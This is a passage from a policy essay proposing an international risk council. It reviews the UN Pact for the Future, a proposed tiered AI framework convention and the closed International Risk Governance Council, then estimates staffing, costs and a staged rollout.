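| Guterres's proposal, March 2023 | Standing authority to convene a platform | No, only "a set of protocols" |
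| Third revised draft of the Pact for the Future, 2024 | A request to write protocols for states to consider | No, platforms "will not be a standing institution or entity" |
| Final Pact, September 2024 | A request to "consider approaches" within existing authorities | The text on global shocks does not mention a platform |

The Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank, quoted the third revised draft of *The Pact for the Future* and defended platforms against the charge that they were a "power grab". That suspicion may help explain the wording of the final Pact (United Nations, 2024). The relevant passage emphasises national consent and says that any new approach must not duplicate the work of existing UN bodies. It also says that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock.

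The Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote on 22 September 2024 (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria found even this text too strong and proposed a late amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty (Global Issues, *Pact for the Future*, 2024), but the Assembly decided not to act on it.

Little has followed. The UN's progress page, *Action 54(a)*, lists two steps completed by mid-2025, an internal task team and a short paper, and consultations with governments planned for the end of that year. Ponzio and colleagues track this part of the Pact with four indicators, all amounts of money. They report that grants from the Pandemic Fund rose and money for humanitarian emergencies fell, but neither figure shows whether the UN would coordinate better in the next crisis.

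Governments refused to approve a temporary platform that had no power over them, so they are unlikely to agree by consensus to a permanent council with binding duties. Some might find the Council easier to accept, because its member states would control its standards and penalties, whereas the platform would have given one official the initiative. Even so, the founders should not begin with a negotiation that requires every UN member to agree.

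### The framework convention on AI

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-part treaty, distinct from the Council of Europe's AI treaty. States would first sign a general convention with shared aims and a regular conference of members. They would then negotiate protocols, each with firm duties on one subject, and could sign each protocol separately.

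The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks and sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible global risk would need no common international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence based on common standards.
- Riskier systems could run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Systems with unacceptable risk could not be developed until better safeguards existed.

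The protocol would also need a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and check compliance, the joint laboratory, and a body to settle disputes. A core group of states could start, but the rules would eventually have to cover every country, since a single country outside them could build a dangerous system.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues call the plan highly ambitious. They acknowledge that rivalry between states could defeat it and that tools for tracking computing power and measuring a model's dangers were not yet ready. UN members have since chosen a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, neither of which can license or prohibit anything.

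The Council could use the same legal form for much weaker duties. It has worked well at least once. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but governments added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Climate negotiators had a harder time. They adopted a convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

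A framework can impose almost no obligations for years if governments sign the easy part and postpone the rest. To avoid this, the Council's founding convention should itself require members to supply data and admit reviewers. Later protocols could add new risks and technical standards.

### A council that ran out of funders

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) had a name similar to the proposed Council's but no power over states. It began in Geneva in 2003 as a foundation where officials, scientists and companies could discuss risks on neutral ground, and the Swiss government helped start it. Portugal's science minister was the first chair of its board. *The International Risk Governance Council*, a history by eight people who took part in its work, describes what it did and why it closed.

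Its best-known product was a general method for assessing and managing risks, published in 2005. Researchers in China later applied the method to subjects from food safety to school bullying. A former OECD director called the organisation "the scout before the caravan". It also published reports on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, space debris and other subjects, often before governments had paid them much attention.

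Even an adviser without formal powers can be cautious about what it publishes as its own view. The IRGC's 2010 report on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to slow global warming appeared under its authors' names because the board was uncomfortable issuing it as the organisation's view. The IRGC later did the same with a few other controversial subjects. The Council could copy this for findings its members cannot agree on, as the IMF does with its staff disclaimers.

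The IRGC's early funders included two Swiss government agencies, the insurer Swiss Re and energy companies such as Électricité de France. The governments of Austria, the United States, China and South Korea also gave money or help in kind. After a Swiss government review, the IRGC moved in 2012 to the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, which then provided most of its money. The move was meant to benefit Swiss research and education more.

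That made it harder to find other funders. The IRGC was part university centre and part think tank that served an international audience. Its leaders considered mergers with other Swiss organisations but closed it in 2023 and transferred its assets to a Swiss energy laboratory. The former participants say no other organisation has fully taken over its roles as a neutral meeting place, a network of experts and a source of early attention to neglected risks. Their verdict deserves some caution because they had devoted years to the IRGC and admit that their evidence of its impact is mostly anecdotal.

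Governments could also free-ride on the IRGC by using its reports without paying for them. A single generous host can solve this for a while, but the host will eventually want work that serves its own needs. The Council should therefore have compulsory dues, set by an agreed formula, once it has a treaty. Compulsory dues can still go unpaid, as the UN's arrears show, so the Council would also need a reserve.

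### One central body or a network

Some scholars would not create a central body at all. Faude and Abbott (2026) argue that networks of overlapping institutions may survive shocks better because when one institution fails, another can take over some of its work. The American withdrawal from WHO, for example, did not stop regional health agencies from tracking outbreaks. A central body also gives a powerful state a single target to capture or block.

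Suppose disputes among its members stop any given organisation from acting in 30% of crises. A single central body would then fail to act that often. If five organisations could each do the job, and their disputes were independent, all five would fail together in only about 0.2% of crises (0.3⁵).

Their disputes would not be independent, however, because the same governments belong to most international organisations. If a major power blocked all of them at once in 10% of crises, the network would fail in about 10% of crises and the central body in 37%. The network still does much better, but the example assumes that all five organisations can respond and that one of them will.

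That assumption is often wrong. Rhodes and Kemp found no global organisation with a mandate to manage super-volcanic eruptions, so there is nobody to take over if monitoring fails. Where several organisations share a subject, each may expect another to act or see only part of the danger, as happened in finance before 2008. Networks are good at keeping existing work going, but they do not ensure that someone starts work on a neglected risk or answers for missing it.

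The Council could fill this gap without replacing the network. It would have a duty to look for risks that no one covers, publish a list each year and name the organisation best placed to take on each risk. Other bodies would keep their own data and their right to issue warnings without the Council's approval, so they could carry on if a major power paralysed the Council.

Under this arrangement, governments could use the Council as a reason to spend less on the IMF's surveillance or WHO's outbreak monitoring, which would leave the world with fewer independent sources of warning. The Council's evaluators should check whether other bodies' monitoring budgets fall after it opens, because a fall may mean the Council is weakening the system.

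### Size and cost

Existing bodies give a rough idea of the cost, based on rounded figures from recent budgets and staff counts. The IMF spends about $1.5 billion a year on administration and has about 3,100 staff, or roughly $480,000 per employee, including offices, travel and an expensive board. The IAEA, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, has a regular budget of about €430 million and about 2,500 staff, or roughly €172,000 ($200,000) per employee. The IAEA figure is somewhat too low because voluntary contributions pay for some of the staff.

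The IPCC appears far cheaper, partly because its budget excludes its scientists' unpaid work and the other offices that governments support. It spends less than 10 million Swiss francs in a typical year and has a secretariat of about 15 people. If 650 authors each gave a quarter of their time, they would contribute about 163 years of work annually. At $200,000 per year of work, that would cost about $33 million.

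The Council's main work would be country reviews. Suppose it fully reviewed the 30 states whose failures would do the most harm abroad once every three years, or ten a year. If each review took seven staff 20 weeks, these reviews would require 1,400 staff-weeks a year. Shorter reviews of 160 other states every six years would mean about 27 a year. At three staff for eight weeks each, they would add 648 staff-weeks. The total is 2,048 staff-weeks a year, or about 45 full-time staff who each work 46 weeks.

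| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Country reviews | 45 |
| Examining ten frontier AI developers twice a year, on four questions | 50 |
| Analysis of five other fields and the links between them | 50 |
| A second, independent warning team | 15 |
| Data and statistics | 20 |
| Legal work, decisions on deletions, and evaluation | 20 |
| Management, security, computing and administration | 50 |
| Total | 250 |

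With 250 staff, the Council would cost $50 million a year at the IAEA's spending per staff member and $120 million at the IMF's. The higher figure is probably closer, because AI specialists are expensive and sites holding sensitive data need strong security. Neither figure includes the reviewers governments would lend.

Even at the higher estimate of $120 million a year, the Council would cost less than 4% of the UN's proposed budget for 2027. But that is about three times the amount Guterres proposed to cut from that budget, so the Council could hardly be funded from UN savings. Separate financing would be safer. One possible rule would cap each state's share of the dues at 15%, or $18 million a year at the higher estimate. A reserve of $36 million would then cover the loss of the largest contributor for two years. Smaller contributors would have to pay more, but no single government could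 close the Council by leaving.

### Starting in stages

The founders could begin with voluntary pilot reviews, then set up a secretariat shared with existing organisations, and introduce binding duties last. That way, they would not have to pay for all 250 staff at once. The thresholds below are suggestions. The founders should set the final thresholds before the first review so that supporters cannot lower them afterwards.

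| Stage | What happens | Staff and yearly cost | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, years 1 to 3 | Ten states accept reviews of outbreak preparedness and of their dependence on a few AI and cloud suppliers | 25 staff, $5–12 million | At least eight full reports published; half of the main recommendations carried out within 18 months; at least two useful findings that existing bodies had missed |
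| Shared secretariat, years 4 to 6 | Staff on loan from WHO, the IMF, the FSB and others publish a joint risk map and issue warnings | 100 staff, $20–48 million | 80% of data arrive on time; governments answer two-thirds of the most serious warnings by the deadline; no funder pays more than 20% |
| Binding duties, from year 7 | A treaty requires members to supply data and admit reviewers | 250 staff, $50–120 million | Before the treaty takes effect, at least 40 states ratify it, including 15 of the 30 whose failures would do the most harm |

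The pilot's second test should not count reforms that governments had already planned. The IMF's figure of 54% appears to include them, so reaching half without them would be a considerable achievement. Outside evaluators should judge all the tests, since the Council's staff would know that their jobs could depend on the results.

Because the pilot is voluntary, its success would show that the method can work, but not that reluctant governments would accept it. The founders could reduce this problem by including at least two large economies and naming any state that withdrew after seeing a draft. Naming states might discourage some volunteers, but it would show whether participants stayed in the pilot after a critical draft.

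In the second stage, an existing organisation could host the secretariat. The OECD houses FATF's secretariat in Paris, and the Bank for International Settlements houses the FSB's in Basel. Hosting saves money and time, and the Council could start without the legal status of an international organisation. The IRGC's experience suggests that the host should not choose the Council's subjects or become its main source of money.

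Governments might also be content to stop at the second stage, where they can look cooperative without accepting firm duties. A fixed end date for each stage would help. If the Council had not passed the test by then, it would close unless its members voted to continue. This could end a useful body too soon, particularly if one hostile government had delayed the work, so a single two-year extension would be a reasonable safeguard.

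A crisis could shorten the timetable. The FSB was created after the 2008 financial crisis, and WHO created its emergencies programme after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The founders should therefore draft the treaty during the pilot instead of waiting until year 7. Governments may have only a few months to act after a disaster before public attention moves on, and they are more likely to adopt an existing text than to write a good one in a hurry.
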